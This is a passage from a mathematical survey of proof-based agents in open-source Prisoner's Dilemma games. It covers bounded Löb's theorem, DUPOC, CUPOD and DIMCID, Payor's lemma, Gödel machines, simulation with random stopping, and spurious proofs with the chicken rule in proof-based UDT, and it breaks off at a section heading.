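The choice of ⊥ no longer causes trouble, because S has no single proof of Con(k) for all k. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that he could have relied on Pudlák's work for a fairly quick proof, except that the agents' sentences often refer to the lengths of the proofs in question. This is why his theorem carries k through the whole argument.

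Each of the three facts about provability now has a cost in symbols. Let c stand for a constant, which may differ from one use to the next:

- **Necessitation:** if S proves ∀k A(k) in N symbols, then S proves that for every k, A(k) has a proof of at most N + c log k symbols. The extra symbols substitute the number k into the general statement.
- **Distribution:** if A → B has a proof of a symbols and A has one of b symbols, then B has a proof of about a + b symbols, plus c log k to write out B when B mentions k.
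- **Inner necessitation:** if A has a proof of at most a symbols, then □_a A has a proof of at most P(a) symbols, where P is some fixed function. S proves this too.

The argument also needs an intermediate budget g(k), much smaller than k. The parametric diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) for which S proves, for all k at once,

ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → φ(k)).

The following reasoning takes place inside S, for an arbitrary large k:

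1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. Then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → φ(k) has a proof of about g(k) + c log k symbols, by the definition of ψ(k).
3. By inner necessitation, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) has a proof of at most P(g(k)) symbols.
4. Together these give a proof of φ(k) with about g(k) + P(g(k)) + c log k symbols. If that total is at most k, then □_k φ(k) holds.
5. By the hypothesis of the theorem, φ(k) follows.
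6. Steps 1 to 5 establish □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → φ(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). The argument is the same for every large k, so S has a single proof of ψ(k) for all of them, of some length N.
7. For each large k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most N + c log k symbols. If that is at most g(k), then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) holds.
8. From steps 6 and 7, φ(k) follows.

Steps 1 to 8 form one proof that works for all large k. A proof of φ(k) for a particular k then needs only a fixed number of symbols plus c log k, which is less than k once k is large enough.

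To apply this to DUPOC, let φ(k) be "DUPOC_k(DUPOC_k) = C". S proves ∀k (□_k φ(k) → φ(k)) from the code, because the program returns C if its search succeeds. So two copies of DUPOC cooperate when k is above some threshold, and each gets 2. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the only payoff above 2 comes from exploiting DUPOC.

Unlike a failure certificate, the proof that DUPOC finds grows only with log k, so it fits more easily within a larger budget. Two DUPOC agents also don't need the same budget. In the version Critch announced on his blog, the agent searches for proofs up to length k plus a small allowance for the size of the opponent's code. Agents with budgets m and n cooperate whenever both exceed a common threshold.

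### How large the budget has to be

The budget has to exceed the overhead in step 4, where the proof of φ(k) includes a verification that costs P(g(k)). Step 7 pulls in the opposite direction, because g(k) must be large enough to hold a proof of ψ(k). The two requirements are

N + c log k ≤ g(k) and g(k) + P(g(k)) + c log k ≤ k.

Critch assumed that the work S needs to verify a proof grows linearly with the proof's length, so that P(a) is at most a constant times a. If that constant is 10, g(k) can be as large as k/20, and both requirements hold easily once k is large. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, P is instead their polynomial of degree 16, and the proof of that bound takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean code. With such a P, g(k) has to stay below about the sixteenth root of k while still exceeding a multiple of log k. A function such as (log k)² meets both requirements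 once k is large enough, because any fixed power of log k eventually falls well below any fixed root of k. The theorem therefore still holds with the weaker bound, but the threshold may be far higher.

The degree strongly affects how large k must be. If every constant is 1 and we drop the smaller terms, g(k) is log₂ k and the second requirement becomes (log₂ k)^16 ≤ k. For k = 1,000,000, the left side is about 20^16, or 6.6 × 10^20, far more than the budget. The requirement fails from k = 3 until k reaches about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. With degree 4 instead of 16, it would hold from k = 65,536, and with degree 2, from k = 16.

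These figures are illustrative. The real constants are unknown, degree 16 is an upper bound on the work of verification, and a smarter proof of cooperation might avoid most of that work. An agent whose budget falls short of the requirement may still cooperate, because the requirement is sufficient for this argument but nobody has shown that it is necessary. No published result appears to give the threshold for DUPOC in any specific proof system.

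Levine made the missing number an open problem in September 2026. Given a proof of □P → P in k symbols, he asks how long the shortest proof of P may have to be. Formally, the task is to find the least function F for which

⊢_k (□P → P) implies ⊢_{F(k, |P|)} P,

where |P| is the length of P. An upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system would, in his words, turn Löb's argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

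The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem already gives a polynomial bound, but without the constants. Lines 1 to 6 don't use the given proof of □P → P, so their length depends only on P. Line 8 completes a proof of ψ that is a little longer than the given proof, and line 9 turns it into a proof of □ψ by checking it, with a polynomial increase in length. The open questions are what the constants are and whether another way of proving P is shorter than checking the whole proof.

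Levine also proposes computing the threshold for two copies of bounded FairBot in a specific system. As a smaller first experiment, he suggests running a bounded proof search in some weak theory for two explicitly given agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. He asks whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the agents' code. Levine says the language models Claude and GPT generated the more than 100 pages of open problems that accompany his survey while he was writing it.

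He states the problem as establishing the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then using the "repaired cooperation argument", but he defines neither phrase. Internal domination most likely means that S itself must prove the two requirements above for all large k, since steps 4 and 7 take place inside S. For DUPOC this is routine, because S can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

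It becomes a real restriction in Critch's more general theorem, which replaces the search limit k in the hypothesis by a function f(k). Let f(k) be k if no proof of length at most k ends in a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough for the theorem, but S cannot prove that it does. S can prove that no contradiction has a proof of length at most f(k), because if there is a contradiction of length at most k, then f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. So S proves □_{f(k)} ⊥ → ⊥ for all k at once. If f only had to grow fast enough, without S being able to prove it, the theorem would let S prove ⊥. The repaired argument may be a version of Critch's proof that establishes the growth inside S, though Levine does not say what needed repair.

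### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter way to prove this kind of cooperation. His lemma states:

if S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

The proof has five lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

Line 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so the lemma also follows from that theorem. But Payor's proof needs neither the self-referential sentence ψ nor inner necessitation, because the lemma has a stronger hypothesis than Löb's theorem. The designer can satisfy this hypothesis by changing what the agent searches for.

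Let A be "I cooperate" and B be "the opponent cooperates". A FairBot looks for a proof of B. Payor's agent looks for a proof of □A → B, that is, "if my cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates". Suppose the opponent is the same kind of agent, so that it cooperates exactly when □(□B → A) holds. Since A implies □B → A, S proves that □A implies □(□B → A), which is the opponent's condition for cooperating. So S proves □A → B, and the first agent finds this proof and cooperates. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that the opponent cooperates.

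The post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, which credits Critch with proposing this route to self-cooperation, compares the two arguments using possible worlds. The method is to assume that the agent defects and trace what follows through a chain of worlds, each representing what one agent supposes about the other. The contradiction appears two worlds deep with Payor's condition, at "I imagine you imagining me", and four worlds deep with FairBot's.

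*Is there only one FairBot?* observes, however, that without a limit on proof length, Payor's agent behaves exactly like FairBot. If B is provable, then so is □A → B. Conversely, suppose Payor's agent cooperates, so that □A → B is provable. The agent cooperates exactly when such a proof exists, so by inner necessitation A implies □A, which implies □□A. Distribution then gives □B. This argument uses inner necessitation, the third fact about provability, which the cooperation proof avoided.

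A comment on the same post shows that some other self-cooperating agents differ from FairBot. One cooperates exactly when □□B holds. Löb's theorem implies that it cooperates with a copy of itself, and no opponent can exploit it if PA is sound. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot.

For agents with a budget, Payor suggests trying longer and longer proofs. His agent cooperates if, for some i up to k, it finds a proof of length at most i of the sentence

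"if my cooperation has a proof of length at most i + d, then the opponent cooperates",

where d is a constant. He claims that two such agents cooperate if both budgets are large enough and otherwise both defect, and that his agent can also cooperate with DUPOC. The constant d is there to cover the step from the proof the agent has found to a proof that the agent cooperates.

That step requires S to verify the proof the agent has found, and nobody has shown that a constant number of extra symbols is enough. Critch's assumption allows the number to grow in proportion to i, and the proven bound is a polynomial in i. If more than d extra symbols are needed, the agent may cooperate even though its cooperation has no proof of length i + d. The sentence it proved is then true only because its "if" part is false, and the opponent can defect and get 3.

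A designer could restore safety by replacing i + d with P(i), where P now also covers the few symbols that lead from the verification to the agent's cooperation. The cooperation proof still works, but its second line now starts from a proof of P(i) symbols and must produce one that fits within the opponent's budget. Since i must be at least a multiple of log k, the requirement is again roughly that P(log k) stay below k. Payor's lemma simplifies the argument, but in this version it doesn't remove the overhead.

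### DIMCID

Löb's theorem also applies to agents that their designers never meant to be self-confirming. DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies your defection") seems to defect only against opponents that would take advantage of it:

```
def DIMCID_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "if DIMCID_k(opp) = C, then opp(DIMCID_k) = D"):
        return D
    return C
```

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. This includes CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot never defects and DIMCID's proof search therefore seems bound to fail. The result contradicts Critch, Dennis and Russell, who in 2022 gave this match as an example in which DIMCID cooperates.

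Let p be "DIMCID_k defects against the opponent" and q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID_k". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". The proof that it defects is short:

1. By the code, p holds exactly when □_k(p or q) holds.
2. A proof of p is also, with a few added symbols, a proof of "p or q".
3. So S proves that if p has a proof within k, then p is true.
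4. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, p has a proof for all large k, so DIMCID defects.

This does not depend on the opponent's action q. When DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, so the sentence "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Such proofs also mislead agents that compare several actions by proving what each would lead to.

Step 2 needs a small correction, because a proof of p with exactly k symbols becomes a proof of "p or q" with slightly more than k. Critch's general theorem covers this case. If f(k) is a little below k, S can prove that □_{f(k)} p implies p, and the conclusion is the same.

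Critch had reached this result years before the 2022 example. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1* defines an agent with the same condition, which is supposed to feel indignant at opponents who would respond to its kindness with defection. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* shows that this agent defects against everyone when there is no limit on proof length. When Critch announced the bounded theorem, he added that the version with a limit on proof length also defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, for large k.

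The result also settles the match between DUPOC and DIMCID, another of the ten open problems from 2022. For large k, DIMCID defects, so DUPOC cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates. DUPOC therefore defects too, and both get 0.

CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies your cooperation") looks similar but avoids the problem. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds none. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part of the sentence true. By soundness, the opponent then cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates with its copy for large k, and it also cooperates with CooperateBot, whereas DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.

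## Choosing the fallback action

A fallback looks like a setting for caution. DUPOC defects when it is unsure, so a designer who wants a more trusting agent might make cooperation the fallback instead. CUPOD does exactly that:

```
def CUPOD_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(CUPOD_k) = D"):
        return D
    return C
```

With large budgets, two DUPOC agents cooperate with each other and two CUPOD agents defect. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD agents to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC agents, because CUPOD never exploits an opponent and DUPOC sometimes does. CUPOD defects only when it has found a proof that the opponent defects, and by soundness the opponent then does defect. DUPOC with a small budget defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

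### Why copies do the opposite of their fallback

Two DUPOC agents cooperate by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, which also applies to two CUPOD agents. Let φ(k) be "CUPOD_k(CUPOD_k) = D". CUPOD_k defects against itself if it finds a proof of φ(k), so a proof within the budget would make φ(k) true. By the theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both agents find it, defect, and get 0.

When a designer makes one action the fallback, the agent searches for a proof about the other action. Copies of the agent with large search budgets take that other action when they face each other.

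The fallback takes effect when the budget is too small. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves, so a search with budget k must fail if k is less than the length of φ(k). Two CUPOD agents with such a budget cooperate and get 2 each, while two DUPOC agents defect and get 0. Raising the budget far enough reverses both results, so a designer who checked CUPOD only at small budgets would wrongly expect two CUPOD agents to cooperate at large ones.

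Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect too. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt DUPOC-like policies before disclosing how they work. This is an analogy, because their theorems cover only programs that search for proofs.

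### DUPOC against CUPOD

The match between DUPOC and CUPOD was the third of the ten open problems from 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They pointed out that exchanging C and D in the agents' code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A sentence could have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one, or none, so the symmetry between the programs is not enough to prove that they play opposite actions.

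Duclaux and colleagues close the gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its extra axiom doesn't say which of the two action constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, is 0 and which is 1. The argument, which they call transposition, has five steps:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D everywhere in it. Each logical step is still valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which constant occurs. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and the extra axiom turns into its own mirror image, which S also has as an axiom. The result is a proof of the mirror-image sentence. It has the same length, since every symbol counts as one.
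2. Exchanging the constants in the sentence "program π plays a against program ρ" gives "the mirror image of π plays the other action against the mirror image of ρ".
3. So if we replace both programs in a match by their mirror images, each plays the opposite of what the original played. A program that always cooperates becomes one that always defects. A program that searches for φ becomes one that searches for the mirror image of φ with the same budget, and by step 1 the two searches succeed or fail together.
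4. Now let a program meet its own mirror image, and suppose that the program plays a and the mirror image plays b. Replacing both by their mirror images gives the same match with the seats exchanged. By step 3 the mirror image now plays the opposite of a. But it is still facing the same opponent, so it plays b. Therefore b is the opposite of a.
5. DUPOC and CUPOD with the same budget are mirror images, so one cooperates and the other defects. If DUPOC were the one to cooperate, its opponent would be exploiting it, which soundness rules out. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

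This holds at every budget k, with no threshold. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1.

Step 2 takes some care because a sentence of S can refer to a program only by a number. If DUPOC had the code 500 and CUPOD the code 700, exchanging c_C and c_D would leave both numbers unchanged, so a sentence about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by a recipe that contains the constants. The recipe for DUPOC is "take program 500 and write c_C for its first action value and c_D for its second". The recipe for CUPOD also starts from program 500 but has the constants in the other order. Exchanging the constants then turns each name into the other.

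The result settles the open problem for this proof system, but it doesn't apply to a system that writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1. PA has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number, and exchanging 0 and 1 turns it into the false statement that 1 is not the successor of any number. A proof in such a system therefore need not have a mirror image, so the argument fails at step 1.

For this one match, the argument doesn't need the equal lengths in step 1. If DUPOC found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, exchanging the constants would give a proof, of whatever length, that DUPOC defects. By soundness DUPOC would then defect, but DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates. So DUPOC's search fails, and by the mirrored argument so does CUPOD's. The argument does rely on S treating the two actions alike and on the agents having the same budget.

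### Which defectors CUPOD recognises

In this match, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within k. Each is true only because a search fails, and proving that a search fails takes a long proof. In several other matches, nobody knows whether such a proof fits within k, but here the transposition argument shows that it doesn't.

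CUPOD therefore finds a proof that DefectBot defects, since this follows directly from DefectBot's code, but it finds no such proof for DUPOC, which defects as its fallback. When the budget is large, CUPOD also finds proofs of defection for agents that defect because their own proof searches succeed, such as DIMCID and a copy of CUPOD.

CUPOD's match with CIMCIC, the agent that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", was the fifth open problem. Duclaux and colleagues reduce it to two questions about proof length. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both agents cooperate. Otherwise CIMCIC defects by fallback, and CUPOD defects too if it can prove this within k. If it can't, CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. As in the match between CupodTrollBot and DUPOC, showing that either proof fits within k would settle the bounded consistency problem.

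An opponent can benefit from CUPOD's fallback without running a proof search. A program that always defects gets 3 from CUPOD every time if its code is too tangled for CUPOD to prove the defection within k. Against DUPOC, tangled code can only lower the opponent's payoff, because DUPOC defects when it can't find a proof of cooperation.

The table gives the payoffs to each agent for large, equal budgets, as they follow from the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues prove.

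| Opponent | DUPOC gets | CUPOD gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| DBot | 3, or 2 if a failure certificate fits | 2 |
| DUPOC | 2 | −1 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 0 |

DUPOC does at least as well as CUPOD against every program in Duclaux and colleagues' main set of eight. Under the convention that certificates don't fit, CUPOD appears in none of the equilibria they list for that set. DUPOC survives in all of their 1,000 simulated populations and CUPOD in none. A larger set includes an exception, a program that defects only against DUPOC. CUPOD cooperates with this program and gets 2, whereas DUPOC gets 0.

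CUPOD can recognise DUPOC's defection if DUPOC has a large budget k and CUPOD has a far larger budget m. A proof that CUPOD cooperates would have to show that CUPOD's search with budget m fails. By Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound, the length of such a proof is at least some fixed power of m, which exceeds k if m is large enough. DUPOC therefore finds no proof and defects. S can prove this by checking every string of up to k symbols. If m is large enough to hold that check, CUPOD finds the proof and defects as well, so both get 0.

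Exchanging the two actions gives the reverse case. If DUPOC's budget is far larger than CUPOD's, DUPOC can prove that CUPOD's search fails, and both cooperate. But the length of a proof that checks every string grows exponentially with the smaller budget, so the gap would have to be enormous unless a much shorter proof exists.

An agent may need a second fallback in games with more than two actions. Critch and colleagues add an action called encroachment to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from mutual encroachment. Their proposed agent, CDEBot, cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and encroaches if both searches fail. It should cooperate with DUPOC and reach mutual defection with an agent that encroaches unless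 it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues left the construction of CDEBot as an open problem. A proof of mutual defection must establish that CDEBot's first search failed, so the second search needs a certificate about the first. Giving the second search a stronger theory, as PrudentBot does for its DefectBot check, might supply one.

### The Gödel machine

An agent with no opponent also needs a fallback to compare its options with. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary method for acting in its environment, such as a learning algorithm. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's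 life.

A Gödel machine's searcher produces candidate replacement programs together with proofs about them. The fallback is to keep the present program, which goes on acting and searching. Unlike the four-line agent, which takes its fallback only after its search ends, a Gödel machine acts on its fallback while it searches. The search has no fixed budget and no point at which it fails. Until the searcher finds a replacement, the machine performs only as well as its initial program.

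To switch at a time t, the machine needs a proof that

u(state at t with the switch bit set to 1) > u(state at t with the switch bit set to 0),

where u is the utility function. Setting the bit to 1 starts the candidate program, and leaving it at 0 continues the present one. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof also takes time. The inequality compares two versions of the state that differ only in this bit. It therefore doesn't become true merely because the machine doesn't switch, unlike the "if I cooperate" sentence that misleads DIMCID.

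The right-hand side already includes the value of any better program the searcher might find later. Suppose the present program earns 10 a day and has 100 days left, and that after 10 days its searcher will find a program that earns 20 a day. Continuing is then worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 20 = 1,900. A candidate that earns 12 a day but drops the search is worth only 100 × 12 = 1,200, so the machine should not switch to it. A candidate that earns 12 a day and keeps the search is worth 10 × 12 + 90 × 20 = 1,920, which is better than continuing.

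Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher, meaning that switching is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and the machine may then prove that a harmful switch is useful.

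The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either side. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out. Such a rewrite speeds up the search without ending it, so the proof doesn't need to predict what the search will find.

A candidate that abandons the search is harder to justify, because the proof needs an upper limit on what the search could still have gained. Sometimes the environment sets this limit. Schmidhuber describes a machine whose initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever, since no later discovery could earn more.

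Schmidhuber also allows a version with ≥ in place of >, which switches if it proves that the new program is no worse. This version can therefore switch when the two options are tied, while the original takes the fallback.

Incompleteness limits what a Gödel machine can gain. Even with unlimited time, it must pass over any improvement that it cannot prove useful from its axioms. With limited time and memory, it also misses improvements whose proofs it cannot find soon enough. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves that any switch is worthwhile. In those cases, it runs its initial program for its whole life and spends time on a proof search that yields nothing.

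He argues that this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. That seems too quick, since engineers often adopt changes that have tested well, even without proof that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaced the proof with this kind of testing.

### Simulation with random stopping

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way around this in 2019, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which sometimes acts without looking. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the program in a form close to this:

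```
def GroundedFairBot(opp):
    if random() < ε:          # true with probability ε
        return C
    return opp(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each level stops the chain with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 1/0.05 = 20 levels on average, and the chance that it exceeds 100 levels is about 0.6%. The program at the last level cooperates without running its opponent, and every level above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

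Copies of this simulating program end up with the action they take without simulating their opponent. If the designer changed that action to defection, every level of simulation would copy it, and both players would defect. Copies of DUPOC or CUPOD with large budgets instead end up with the action that is not their fallback.

Whenever the grounded bot cooperates blindly, DefectBot exploits it and gets 3. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot averages 0.15, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defection is more profitable only when ε exceeds 2/3. A smaller ε reduces the grounded bot's loss but lengthens the chain, to an average of 100 levels when ε = 0.01.

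In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that this program is easy to implement and works against opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. A proof-based agent facing such an opponent might always take its fallback action.

Oesterheld proves that the grounded bot and the version of DUPOC with no limit on proof length cooperate with each other. Let φ be "the grounded bot cooperates with DUPOC". If φ is provable, DUPOC cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, the grounded bot does too, whether it acts blindly or copies DUPOC. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The proof for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because "if CIMCIC cooperates, the grounded bot cooperates" follows directly from the grounded bot's code.

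PrudentBot needs a change first, because it cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and the grounded bot defects against it only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that this probability is at least some threshold θ. With ε = 0.05, the two programs cooperate if θ is 0.95 or less.

CUPOD cooperates with the grounded bot as well. It searches for a proof that the grounded bot is certain to defect. No such proof exists, because the grounded bot always has some chance of cooperating. CUPOD therefore falls back on cooperation, the grounded bot cooperates in return, and both get 2.

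Random stopping works less well with three or more players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 with ε = 0.05. The number of simulations then tends to grow, and the process may never end. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids the growth but can leave a player unable to tell who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate, players 2 and 3 can each gain by defecting, and player 1 can punish either of them. If player 1 runs player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only be responding to a defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

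They solve this by fixing the depth in advance. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence, so each simulated program has a smaller count and the process must end. If the players share the random sequence, such programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. Cooper and colleagues show that without a shared sequence, no simulation-based program can achieve all the equilibria that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing source code.

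## Choosing among several actions by proving what each would lead to

Each agent described so far searches for a proof of one sentence, and its designer decides in advance which action a proof should trigger. An agent can also compare its actions itself. For each action a, it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I do a, the result is u", then takes the action with the highest proven result, or a default action if it has proved nothing. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* proposed such an agent, and decision theorists now call the approach proof-based updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates an action by assuming that the agent's algorithm returns it everywhere the algorithm runs.

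Write A() for the action that the agent's program returns and U() for the payoff that the world returns. The world is also a program, which calls A, and the agent has the source code of both:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        for u in payoffs:            # in some fixed order
            if provable("if A() = a, then U() = u"):
                record (a, u)
                break
    if nothing is recorded:
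        return default
    return the action with the highest recorded u
```

Assume for now that the search has no budget, so it finds a proof whenever S has one.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies such an agent to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 in one box, and puts 1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The agent then takes either the second box or both. The world program U calls A once to predict the agent's choice and fill the boxes, and again to pay out. From the world's code alone, S proves that if A() is "one box" the payoff is 1,000,000, and that if A() is "both" the payoff is 1,000. The agent therefore takes only the second box. It doesn't have to work out where in the world its algorithm runs, because a proof about U() covers every place it runs.

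This works only if the agent doesn't come across other proofs about the same actions first.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent gets 5 if it takes the action "five" and 10 if it takes the action "ten". S has short proofs of both facts, but the agent may still take five.

The trouble arises because "if p, then q" is true in S whenever p is false. So if the agent takes five, "if A() = ten, then U() = 0" is true, and so is the same sentence with any other number in place of 0. A valid proof of such a sentence is spurious if the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the action. DIMCID, the agent that defects against everyone, acted on a proof like this.

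Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, derives the spurious proof from Löb's theorem. Suppose that for ten the agent tries the payoff 0 before 10, and that for five it tries 5 first. Let φ be "A() = five". The following reasoning takes place inside S:

1. Suppose φ has a proof.
2. The agent takes only one action, so "A() ≠ ten" has a proof too.
3. "If A() = ten, then U() = 0" therefore has a proof, because its "if" part is refutable.
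4. The agent tries 0 first for ten, so it records 0. For five it records 5, which has a proof from the world's code.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes five, and φ is true.

So S proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The agent takes five and gets 5. S has proved nothing false, since the agent doesn't take ten.

The same argument can't also show that the agent takes ten, or S would be inconsistent. For ten, the argument fails at step 4. To show that the agent records 10 for ten, S would have to prove that the earlier search for a proof of "if A() = ten, then U() = 0" finds none, and S cannot prove this about an unlimited search.

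### How the order of search decides the outcome

Step 4 depends on which payoff the agent tries first. Benson-Tilsen works out the effect for any number of actions, on the assumption that S can prove the true payoff of each. For every action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first one it tried. With two actions and no ties, it takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff tried for the better action is below two numbers, the true payoff of the worse action and the first payoff tried for it. For five and ten this gives:

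| First payoff tried for five | First payoff tried for ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 3 | ten |
| 5 | 7 | ten |
| any | 10 | ten |

In the third row, the agent does not take five, even though a spurious 3 for ten is less than 5. Suppose it did take five. It must then have recorded 3 for ten, and S can verify that it did. If S also proved "A() ≠ five", the agent would record 0 for five, since it tries 0 first, and would take ten. So if "A() ≠ five" is provable then it is true, and by Löb's theorem S proves it. That contradicts the soundness of S, because we supposed that the agent takes five.

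An agent that tries the highest possible payoff first for every action always chooses the best action. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees this when the designer knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. Under any other order, the agent tries a lower payoff first for at least one action. If another action's actual payoff is higher than the lowest of these first payoffs, the agent never takes the action with that lowest first payoff, whatever its actual payoff is.

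An agent can also go wrong by taking proofs from a bad source. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that checks a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes five it gets 5, and if it doesn't take five it gets at most 5". The separate program looks for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. If X has a proof, the agent therefore takes five, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

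This can happen even if nobody designed the separate program maliciously. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that ten is best has to follow this computation, but the proof of X can skip it, because the agent never gets that far. A searcher that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first. If the world pays 0 instead of 10 after the computation, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action, so a test on that world would not reveal the problem.

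### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov formulated a rule in 2011 that makes the agent safe in any order of search. Slepnev's agent applies it before anything else:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

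Step 1 is the chicken rule, which its inventors call "playing chicken with the universe." If S proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes that action.

If S is sound, it never proves A() ≠ a for any action a, so step 1 never returns anything. If S did prove this for one or more actions, the agent would take one of them, and the statement proved about that action would be false.

This also rules out spurious proofs. Suppose S proved "if A() = ten, then U() = 0". S also proves "if A() = ten, then U() = 10" from the world's code, so it would prove A() ≠ ten, which a sound S does not prove. Therefore 10 is the only payoff S proves for ten, and the agent takes ten.

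The drawback is that S can't prove what the agent does. A proof of "A() = ten" would yield a proof of "A() ≠ five", and the chicken rule would make the agent take five. The agent's code and the world's code fully determine the agent's action, but S can't rule out any action. A slightly stronger theory can rule actions out. If the agent searches for proofs in PA and has two actions, then PA plus the assumption that PA+1 is consistent proves that the agent takes ten. Another program can therefore predict the agent if it reasons in a stronger theory than the agent does.

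Starting each search with the highest possible payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule. If S proved A() ≠ ten, it would also prove "if A() = ten, then U() = 10". The agent would then record a payoff of 10 for ten and take that action, making A() ≠ ten false, so a sound S cannot prove A() ≠ ten.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule, although his theorem shows that nothing else works for these agents. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, which evaluate an action by conditioning on it. Conditioning is undefined if the action has probability 0, and immediately taking any such action may only raise its probability to an infinitesimal.

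### What changes with a budget

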